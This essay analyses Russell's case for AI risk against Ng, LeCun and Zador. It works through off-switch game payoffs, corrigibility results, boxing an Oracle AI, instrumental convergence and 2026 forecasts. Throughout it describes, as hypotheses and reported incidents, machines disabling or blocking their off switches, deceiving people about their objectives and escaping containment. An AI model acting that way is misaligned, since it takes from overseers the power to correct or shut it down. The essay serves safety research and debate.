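Russell takes the argument that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and reduces it to a claim that the danger is far off. He answers that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He adds that the Mars comparison is false because it relies on the feeling that people are unlikely even to try moving there in their billions, whereas they are already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

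Russell's point about breathing is good, but the rest of his reply misses part of what Ng said. In the interview Ng assumes that people have settled Mars, so his argument doesn't depend on people staying on Earth. His main claim is that nobody yet knows how to do useful work on the problem. The asteroid comparison doesn't address that claim, because engineers know what an asteroid is and have some idea how to deflect one.

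Ng also misses part of Russell's case. He talks about AI that is "evil" or sentient, and he again targeted "evil superintelligence" in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. Russell's machine can do harm without being malicious or conscious. Ng was also concerned about jobs. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported that he repeated the line about Mars at a conference while predicting that robots would replace workers. According to Stanford GSB (2017), he thought talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses.

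Russell also argues, on page 150, that people who say "it's too soon" are attacking a straw man, because the case for concern doesn't depend on AI arriving soon. He quotes Bostrom, who wrote that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close. As an example of the fallacy, Russell cites AI100's finding of "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind."

That finding is narrower than the view Russell uses it to illustrate, which is that there is nothing to worry about. The AI100 panel said it was contradicting "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press." Such predictions also appeared outside the press. Kelly describes a conference panel of nine leading figures who all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. Bostrom didn't hold the position that AI100 rejected, but other people did, so "weak man" would be a fairer charge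 than "straw man." The AI100 panel was willing to start early on problems it thought were real. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) says it is "not too soon" to debate how society should share the wealth AI produces.

### When waiting is costly

Much of the argument between Russell and Ng depends on numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose preparing for superhuman AI takes 20 years, and the chance of its arriving is 10 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40. If people start now, they finish in year 20, and the chance that it arrives before they finish is 10 percent. If they wait 20 years to start, they finish in year 40, and the chance is 50 percent. Waiting makes an unprepared arrival five times as likely, even though nobody in the example thinks superhuman AI is imminent.

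If people wait s years before starting preparations that take L years, the chance that superhuman AI arrives before they are ready is F(s + L), where F(t) is the chance that it arrives within t years. Under Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years, F is close to zero for the next several decades, so waiting adds almost no risk. Russell's principle about lead times is therefore correct, but it doesn't by itself show that Ng is wrong.

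The skeptic's best answer, which Ng hinted at, is that early work may be wasted because nobody knows what the eventual machines will look like. An engineer in 1850 could have spent a lifetime on aircraft safety without preventing a crash. To account for this in the example, suppose that work in the first 20 years is worth only a fraction as much as later work, and that the chance of arrival rises evenly from 10 percent in year 20 to 50 percent in year 40.

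| Value of a year's work before year 20 | Preparation finished if people start now | Chance of being unprepared | Improvement on waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as later work | Year 20 | 10% | 40 points |
| Half | Year 30 | 30% | 20 points |
| A quarter | Year 35 | 40% | 10 points |
| Nothing | Year 40 | 50% | None |

If early work is worth a quarter as much as later work, 20 early years accomplish as much as 5 later ones, leaving 15 years' work to do. Starting early then reduces the chance of being unprepared by ten percentage points instead of forty. Ten points is a lot when the danger is the loss of human control, and a small group of researchers costs little. But if early work is worth nothing, Russell's asteroid analogy gives no reason to start now.

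Russell has an answer to this, though he doesn't direct it at Ng. He thinks the fault lies in the standard model, which engineers already use, so they can start replacing it without knowing what a superintelligent machine will look like. Whether that works depends on how closely future machines resemble the ones he has in mind. Early work can also influence which designs people choose, whereas work on asteroid defense can't influence what asteroids are like.

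Russell and Kelly are closer on this point than the chapter suggests. Both compare AI to an asteroid, though Kelly imagines one that might hit someday and Russell imagines one already on its way. Russell also mentions that NASA is working on asteroid defenses even though it says no known asteroid poses a significant risk in the next hundred years. Kelly recommends roughly that level of effort for AI.

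### Who counts as an expert?

The last type of denial appeals to expertise. It holds that people who work on AI are not afraid of it, so the fear must come from ignorance. Russell gives three examples on pages 152 and 153. Etzioni wrote that people have feared every new technology, from the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to those who now fear killer robots, because they don't know what it will do to their livelihoods and sense of self. "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better," in Popular Science, claimed that genuine researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them." Kenny assured Congress that anyone who does the science and applies it in business, as IBM had done with Watson, understands that the technology does not support the "fear-mongering."

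Russell sums up all three as "Don't listen to them; we're the experts." That fits Kenny and the magazine. Etzioni, as Russell quotes him, attributes public fear to uncertainty and doesn't mention what experts believe. His fault is instead that he dismisses a worry by guessing at its psychological cause.

The magazine's article is the hardest to defend. According to Russell, it drew on interviews with four researchers, all of whom had told the interviewer that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. Even if all four had been unconcerned, they could not have spoken for a field of many thousands.

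Russell's main reply is a list of people who understood the technology and raised concerns anyway: Turing, Wiener, Minsky, the mathematician I. J. Good, and more recently Gates and Musk, who have supervised or invested in AI research. The list refutes the claim that only the ignorant worry, but it can't show what most researchers think, and Turing and Wiener died decades before the methods Ng and Etzioni work with were developed. Russell could have added a more recent example from Splinter's interview with Ng, which mentions that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

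Both sides appeal to authority. Slate Star Codex valued *Human Compatible* partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about, and joked that people should listen when a distinguished scientist says something is possible. But knowing how current systems work doesn't make someone good at predicting what later ones will do. In 2015, Ng pointed out that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Ng had the expertise to make that observation, but the estimate of hundreds or thousands of years did not follow from it.

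### Forecasts in 2026

Few forecasters now expect artificial general intelligence to take centuries. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey conducted that April and May. The survey used a demanding definition, under which a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the expert panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records.

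Other forecasts give much earlier dates, partly because they use easier definitions. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed a date of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

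Even the most distant of these forecasts predicts an earlier arrival than the invented example. An 80 percent chance of arrival this century, with even odds that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, implies roughly a 40 percent chance within 24 years, compared with 18 percent in the example. Someone who wants to wait would have to reject nearly all of these forecasts or argue that early work is useless.

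## Why not just switch it off, box it in, or merge with it?

Someone who accepts that superhuman AI may be coming can still think it would be easy to stop. In a 1951 radio lecture, Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments." This didn't reassure him much, since he added that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. Russell answers on page 161 that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch and taken steps to protect itself. It would do this even without a wish to live, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its objective.

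Slate Star Codex, though sympathetic, missed that last point when it paraphrased the answer as a claim that a truly malicious AI would hide its malice. Russell's reason, on page 172, is different. He writes that a machine might deceive people into thinking they had given it a reasonable objective, to gain time to pursue the one they actually gave it.

### Incentive and ability

Russell answers that the machine would have both a reason to prevent a shutdown and the ability to do so. LeCun disputes the reason in his remark about self-preservation. AI researchers who say "we can always just switch it off" dispute the ability, though Russell names only Turing as saying it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) refers readers to comments at a 2015 debate held by the foundation behind the Luddite Award.

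A machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if it feels no fear. Suppose it earns 100 points for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 80 points. If it gives up one point to disable the switch, it can expect 99. The same reasoning works for almost any task, which is why Russell counts staying switched on as an instrumental goal. It does assume that the machine takes its own switch into account when it plans. A chess program only chooses among moves on a board, so even an unbeatable one has no reason to stop people from switching it off.

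The case that a machine would be able to stop people from switching it off is weaker. In the Spectrum extract, Russell says that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But Go players start on equal terms, whereas people would start with control of the building, the power supply and the machine's design, and even a much better player can lose from a bad enough position.

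A more practical example in the book is the smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a record that a very large number of computers keep jointly). On page 161 Russell writes that nobody could interrupt such a contract without taking control of many of those computers, which might destroy a large part of the internet or the financial system. A superintelligent machine could use the same technology to protect itself. People might also leave a faulty machine running because they had come to depend on it. Whether the switch works will depend on where people have installed the machine and how soon they notice that something is wrong, so no general argument can settle the question in advance for either Russell or the skeptics.

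### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 conference paper Russell co-wrote, deals only with a robot's incentives. It assumes that the robot can disable its off switch and examines when it would have a reason not to.

The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. Its goal is to maximize U, but it knows only the probabilities of U's possible values. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to allow the action or press the switch.

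Suppose the human knows U, the value of the robot's action, and allows the action only when U is positive. The expected value of deferring to the human is then E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone can either act, with expected value E[U], or switch itself off, with value 0, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse in expectation, because the human can judge each case by its actual value, while the robot must make one choice based on the average.

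For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers, it collects the +10 in seven cases out of ten and the human stops it in the other three, so the average is 7. The robot therefore gains 6 points on average by leaving the switch working.

That gain exists only because the human's decision carries information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a random event such as a lightning strike triggered the switch, waiting would never beat the better of the other two moves. The robot in the game therefore has a reason to preserve a person's control over it, but this reason doesn't extend to allowing a random shutdown such as a power cut.

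If the robot is certain that U is +10 and the human makes a mistake one time in ten, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 9, so the robot no longer has an incentive to defer. The table shows the cases in between.

| Robot's belief about U | Human's mistakes | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% of −20 | None | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 70% chance of +10, 30% of −20 | One in ten | 1 | 0 | 5.7 |
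| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −20 | None | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −20 | One in ten | 9.7 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Certain of +10 | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain of +10 | One in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

With these payoffs and a human who errs one time in ten, the robot defers when it is between about 18 and 95 percent confident that the action is good. It acts without permission above that range and switches itself off below it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

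Russell thinks the robot is right to ignore some people. His example, on page 200, is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a naughty two-year-old, who should not be able to switch it off in the middle of the freeway. Few would disagree, but a superintelligent machine might have grounds to see every adult the same way, since by definition it makes better decisions than they do. It would then defer to them only as long as it remained unsure what they wanted.

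Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, after a point, extra uncertainty makes a robot more willing to defer but less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

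### Errors the machine cannot notice

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is uncertain in the right way. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines a case where it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind Russell's proposal, and it includes the off-switch game.) Carey supposes a 10 percent chance that programmers have put a plus sign where a minus sign should be in the robot's formula for what people value. If they have, the robot is still unsure about one number in the formula, but every number it considers possible makes a harmful action look good.

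In half of the faulty cases, the human loses 50 points if the machine acts. The machine ignores an order to shut down because it treats the order as containing no information that could change its decision. A 5 percent chance of losing 50 points is an average loss of 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2, so no set of instructions makes the machine worth using. When Carey instead hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown order, the human can expect to gain 0.9. But the loss returns if the machine can bypass the point at which the order applies. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button."

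Russell makes a similar admission in the book. On page 201 his robot, Robbie, is certain that its owner, Harriet, values a paperclip at 25 to 75 cents, but she values it at 12 cents. Robbie becomes increasingly confident that the answer is 25 cents. Eventually it stops asking permission and behaves like the fixed-objective machines that Russell wants to replace. Similarly, a robot that has never considered that people might care about the color of the sky will turn it orange if that slightly improves the climate.

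Russell's remedy is never to rule out any preference in advance. He concedes on page 202 that he knows of no working examples of robots that can do this, though he thinks current ideas about machine learning cover the general approach. Slate Star Codex called that assurance "half-meaningless and half-reassuring." It also explained that the remedy is hard because a robot that took every conceivable preference seriously might learn only what Harriet thinks of paperclips at one particular minute in one particular room.

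MIRI called its objection to Russell's approach "fully updated deference." *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with an AI that means to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. Because the AI isn't sure which color that is, it has a reason to consult people, but nothing they say about color will persuade it to stop making paperclips. An AI's uncertainty about its goal helps only if it covers the part that is wrong, which here is making the paperclips at all.

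### Is uncertainty enough, and is it needed?

Even a machine that starts with the right beliefs may not defer. In Russell's example on page 198, a robot can book Harriet an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking has an expected value of 10, and asking her first has one of 18. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the range to −10 to +90, so the robot is 90 percent sure she will be pleased. The expected values are then 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

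The robot still does better by asking, but only by half a point, assuming it hears Harriet's answer correctly. On these numbers, if it misheard slightly more than one answer in a hundred, it would do better to book without asking. The same is true if interrupting her loses more than half a point. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* concerns this weakness, and later work on the game credits it with showing that the main results require human feedback to carry no penalty. Harriet's time is worth something, and a robot that is nearly certain what she wants will interrupt her less often. Russell accepts this on page 199 and says that if she is grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised when the robot occasionally does things she doesn't like.

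Neth also questions whether the machine would value learning at all. The reasoning behind the game resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Following those rules exactly often takes an impractical amount of computing, so a real machine would have to approximate them. An agent that might update wrongly can be better off refusing free evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may also refuse it, because the evidence could be misleading.

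Differences in knowledge between human and machine create another difficulty, which Russell helped to analyze. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its example, a machine helps someone delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has found was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

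| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where a crash is possible, and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 1.75. Both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing, yet the machine bypasses the switch half the time. In some versions of the game, giving the human more information makes the machine defer less.

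The human in this example benefits when the machine acts without asking, so the machine isn't rogue. But people want an off switch for cases in which they can't be sure the machine shares their goals, and they can't tell from the outside whether a machine that acts without asking is doing so for their benefit or for another reason.

Carey later returned to the subject with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which gives four conditions that are together enough for a CIRL machine to shut down when it should. These conditions are demanding for a safety device. For example, the human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine must know what the human has observed.

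Other researchers doubt that uncertainty is necessary. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two alternatives. Designers can adjust a machine's rewards so that it is indifferent to being shut down, or they can build it to act as if it were certain not to be shut down. Carey had already tested a simple form of indifference and found it brittle, because a machine would avoid the shutdown button if it could gain even a trivial amount by doing so.

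In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a strict ranking instead. The machine scores its options separately on deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, and no success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps uncertainty as a requirement but adds others. One is that the machine's preferences about being shut down and its preferences about what to do should not depend on each other.

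The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested telling the robot to fetch the coffee *while not disabling its off switch*, which Russell considered simpler than any of these. Russell replies on page 203 that the robot could obey literally and surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. His *loophole principle* is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write a rule that prevents it. Nayebi's ranking addresses the incentive as well as the act, but it still needs a definition of access to the switch that counts the moat as blocking it.

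Most of these criticisms weaken Russell's remedy but not his reply to the skeptics. If a machine designed to accept shutdown may still have reasons to avoid it, an off switch is even less reliable on a machine that nobody designed that way. A working mechanism that was easy to implement, however, would make "just switch it off" roughly true, though only because somebody had taken the problem seriously enough to build it.

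### The Oracle in the box

If people can't rely on an off switch, they might confine the machine so that it can do no harm. Russell uses *Oracle AI* to mean a system, however intelligent, that can answer questions only with yes, no or a probability. It can read everything humanity has recorded but has no direct access to the internet. People could ask it whether an infection causes Alzheimer's disease, but they would have to give up superintelligent robots and assistants.

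Russell sees three difficulties. The Oracle would study its world as carefully as people study theirs, including the computers it runs on and the people questioning it. If its objective is to give accurate answers quickly, it has an incentive to break out to get more computing power, and to control its questioners so that they ask only easy questions. Nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. In 2026, AI systems got out of supposedly contained tests and into other organizations' computers, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anadolu Agency's account of similar disclosures by Anthropic.

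On page 162, Russell suggests a partial solution in which the Oracle can output only conclusions that follow from its information by logic or probability. People could check mathematically that it obeyed this rule. They would still have to control the part of the system that decides which calculations to run, since that part has an incentive to acquire more computing power and preserve itself.

Still, the Oracle is Russell's preferred fallback. At a 2018 workshop, the Berkeley center he directs asked participants what they would do if they knew superintelligent AI would arrive within a decade. Russell said he would persuade developers to put off building a general-purpose agent, which chooses its own actions in the real world, and to build an Oracle instead while researchers worked on making it provably safe. He thought they might agree because an Oracle would still be worth trillions of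 dollars, and he considered controlling one "almost certainly easier" than controlling an agent.

The second reason is persuasive, but the first overlooks that developers would compare an Oracle with an agent. An Oracle may be worth trillions, but if an agent is worth more, each company has to trust its rivals not to build one. Slate Star Codex thought Russell had missed the best reply to boxing, which follows from his own picture of the future. If nearly everyone uses AI for nearly everything, from driving to choosing what people read, then keeping it in a box is no more realistic than keeping electricity in one. That reply works against the box as a permanent solution, but Russell's fallback was meant to last about ten years and cover a single new kind of machine.

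### Teams and mergers

Kenny wrote to Congress that systems like IBM's augment human intelligence and do not replace workers. Russell writes that a cynic might see this as public relations to sugarcoat the removal of human employees (p. 163). He prefers to treat it as a sensible goal, but he thinks the claim assumes what it needs to prove, because a team whose members have different objectives will fail, and nobody yet knows how to give a machine human objectives.

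The off-switch game suggests that shared objectives would not be enough to keep people in charge. Its two players, a human and a machine, are a team because they receive the same payoff. Yet Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine observes everything the human observes, the team loses nothing when the machine makes every decision without asking. People are needed only while they know something the machine doesn't. That could last a long time if what the machine doesn't know is what people want, but it is a weaker guarantee than "teams" implies.

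A merger is the most extreme form of human-AI teamwork, with electronic hardware joined directly to the brain. Kurzweil looks forward to it and expects human thinking to be mostly non-biological by the late 2030s or 2040s. Musk wants it as a defense, so that the AI "wouldn't be 'other.'" His company Neuralink is working on a permanent link between the human cortex and computers. Russell says the link's nickname, "neural lace," comes from Iain Banks's science fiction.

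Russell is more optimistic about the technology for merging with machines than Slate Star Codex's summary of his answer, "Sounds hard," suggests. On pages 164 and 165 he lists the obstacles. Engineers have to connect and power a device inside living tissue, and scientists understand almost nothing about how the brain performs its higher functions. But he thinks these obstacles may not matter, because implants had shrunk to about a cubic millimeter by 2018 and the brain does much of the adapting itself. People learned to control robot arms and to hear through cochlear implants before anyone had worked out the brain's code for either, so extra memory or a direct channel to a computer might work the same way.

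Russell objects to the future that merging with AI would create. If people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, he writes, they have probably made a mistake. That is a good reason to look for another solution first, but it doesn't show that merging would fail, and Musk might well agree that it is a last resort.

Kurzweil's own description of merging raises a stronger objection. He expects the non-biological part of a merged mind to become so capable that it can model and fully understand the biological part. The human part would then be joined to something far more intelligent than itself, and its future would depend on the other part's goals.

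## If nobody gives a machine human drives, where would the danger come from?

Evolution made people want to survive and to control things. Machines did not evolve, so LeCun thinks designers can simply leave such drives out. People usually sum up this reply as "don't anthropomorphize," and Pinker's complaint about an "alpha-male psychology" is another version of it.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun (2019) made this reply most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American that September, shortly before Russell's book came out. They argue that people wrongly link intelligence with dominance because humans are primates, and among primates intelligence helped individuals get to the top. Their counterexamples are female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans, which mostly live alone. Female orangutans don't seek dominance,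 though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Natural selection gave animals their intelligence and their survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it. In AI, according to the Scientific American article, "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it." That is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Russell accepts. So although LeCun and Russell agree about how intelligence relates to goals, they disagree about what a machine would do with the goals people give it.

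### Why a coffee robot would resist

Russell answers that a machine will try to survive even if nobody builds in that drive, because survival will be a subgoal "of any objective we do build in." His usual example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off.

The off-switch argument applies here too, because a machine that protects itself is more likely to finish the job. It also applies to money and computing power, since having more of them rarely makes a plan less likely to work.

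Russell goes too far when he calls these subgoals "emotions." A subgoal involves no feeling and disappears when it stops being useful. But his argument doesn't depend on the word. The elephants and orangutans show that intelligence doesn't bring an urge to dominate, though Russell never claimed that it does. Zador and LeCun's article doesn't mention subgoals.

### The argument on Facebook

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out the omission. He wrote that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would seek power and resist being shut down, because both would help it make money. Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Zador and others joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

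Russell made his point with a toy *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations, chooses actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance that the human will switch it off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell said nobody could "address" this point because it was a simple mathematical observation.

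He was right about the model, but most of the thread was about whether the model resembles anything people would build. To see what the objections change, suppose in an invented example that the coffee is worth 100 points and there is a 5 percent chance that a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot can do nothing, disable the person, or put a barrier around the switch, which delays the coffee and loses one point.

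| What the robot faces | Leave things alone | Disable the person | Block the switch | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for coffee only | 95 | 100 | 99 | Disable the person |
| 30% chance that people retaliate against an attack and stop the robot | 95 | 70 | 99 | Block the switch |
| Penalty of 1,000 for harming a person | 95 | −900 | 99 | Block the switch |
| Further penalty of 50 for blocking the switch | 95 | −900 | 49 | Leave things alone |

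The top row is Russell's model, and the next row is Zador's main objection. He questioned whether switching off the human was optimal, since a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation. An all-powerful robot wouldn't have that problem, but it could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. The answer is correct, but there is no reason to expect it.

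Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. This was a good answer because Zador, in showing that violence may be a poor way for the robot to protect itself, had accepted that it would have a reason to protect itself.

### LeCun's five answers

Russell told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him "in very simple terms." LeCun resented the remark, which he took as being called stupid. He wrote that he understood instrumental goals perfectly well, but thought they would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards."

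LeCun took a better position on Facebook than the one Russell's chapter attributes to him. In the remark Russell quotes, LeCun says there is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts. On Facebook he accepted that there could be a reason and gave five grounds for not worrying about it.

He first argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, surviving no longer serves its goal, so people can turn it off. This is true of a job with a clear end, but only after the robot has finished. Many of the jobs people most want done, such as running a company or a power grid, have no end.

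LeCun's main answer was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, as in the last two rows of the table. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. He also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. The table partly supports him, because the robot can gain at most 5 points by protecting itself, so even a modest penalty stops it. But a penalty for harming people still leaves the robot free to block the switch, and a penalty for blocking the switch leaves it free to do anything else the designer hasn't thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there were too many such caveats to add one at a time, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before making it safe enough.

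LeCun therefore needed another answer, and he said people would add new terms to a machine's objective when they noticed bad behavior. He compared this to parents teaching children to behave and governments using laws to restrain adults and corporations. He thought machines would be much easier to correct than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines. But he worried that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a gap between their objective and the common good, and that each gap then does more damage, which leaves less time to react. The table suggests a further difficulty. If changing the objective would mean less coffee, the robot has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown.

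If all this failed, LeCun wrote, even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely more intelligent than it is. He added that a second machine built only to neutralize the first would "win every time" if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence for this, and a specialized machine wins only at the task it was built for, so the first machine could get around it by doing something it wasn't built to counter. LeCun called his defensive machines police with authority only over other AI systems. Bengio took Russell to be worried that such machines would carry weapons and could have faulty objectives themselves.

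LeCun also suggested that AI could set the objectives for AI. He compared this to a *generative adversarial network*, in which one neural network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who helped invent the method, replied that such discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed discriminator fails because the generator eventually produces the same thing over and over.

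### Was click-through a wrong objective?

Russell denied that people would have to be stupid to give machines bad objectives, saying "that's what we are doing, all the time." His example was social media systems that choose content to maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, answered that the company had stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier, had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and had taken measures against clickbait.

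Russell replied that this proved his point. He said Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that it had given that objective to a system that was not very smart but was extremely powerful because it connected with billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the story unremarkable because the company took measures to correct bad side effects after they appeared, as people do with any technology.

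Both men were partly right. Able engineers at a rich company deployed a poor objective on an enormous scale, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that only "unbelievably stupid" people would do so with a powerful machine. But the company also changed the objective, as LeCun said people would. The recommendation system could not stop its engineers from rewriting it, so the case can't show what would happen with a machine that could. Russell added that Facebook's wish for profit made the system impossible to switch off, but that obstacle would come from people.

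LeCun also claimed that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be "explicitly designed as such." Russell answered that nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, yet they pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and outmaneuvered everyone else. The example shows that an organization can do enormous harm that nobody designed it to do. It is weaker evidence about machines, since people ran those companies and knew what they were doing.

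### What the two sides conceded

Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could align a machine's objective with their values. He considered it reasonable to think they could, but he wasn't sure. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, whereas Russell was unwilling to accept even the remaining risk when humanity's survival was at stake. He liked Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about what people want. He also worried that a single greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system even if safe designs existed, a possibility the others had hardly discussed.

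Zador agreed that alignment was important and that nobody had solved it, though he considered killer robots a distraction from more serious problems. LeCun listed points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- People can't predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objectives must therefore be open to change, and people must change them when bad effects appear.
- There should be an easy way to train a machine's objective through ordinary interaction, as with children.

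He thought he and Russell differed over how likely people were to accidentally build a machine with a bad objective that they couldn't change and enough power to threaten humanity. He conceded a great deal here, because designers who follow the standard model don't automatically get a machine whose objective people can always change. Someone has to work out how to build one. Russell acknowledged that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset its objective, but he gave up none of his argument.

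LeCun was also calm because, he wrote, essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without further reference to the objective. Until someone had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels." His description of AI systems fit most of them in 2019, but it is out of date now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

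### How many goals make power useful?

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thought that everyone in the thread had missed the question they should have been debating: given what people believe about the objective a machine might have, how probable is it that seeking power is the best way to pursue it? He also concluded that the participants didn't significantly change their minds.

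A simple calculation shows why such a probability might be high. Suppose a machine can end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being switched off, and its goal ranks the ten at random. Each is equally likely to come top, so nine times out of ten the top one is a situation in which the machine is still on. With a hundred situations, the figure is 99 percent. This shows that a machine's goal will often favor staying on, but not that it will favor taking over, because most of those situations may leave people unharmed and in charge of everything else.

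In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general tendency toward the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that the tendencies he did find at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

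An agent with random desires may not try to preserve itself, because it might care most about what happens after it is gone, or might want to be switched off. But people give machines goals such as delivering parcels, making money or finding a cure, and almost all of these require a working machine. This supports Russell, since the objectives people choose should lead to instrumental goals more often than random ones do. It also supports LeCun, because people who choose an objective can choose safeguards too.

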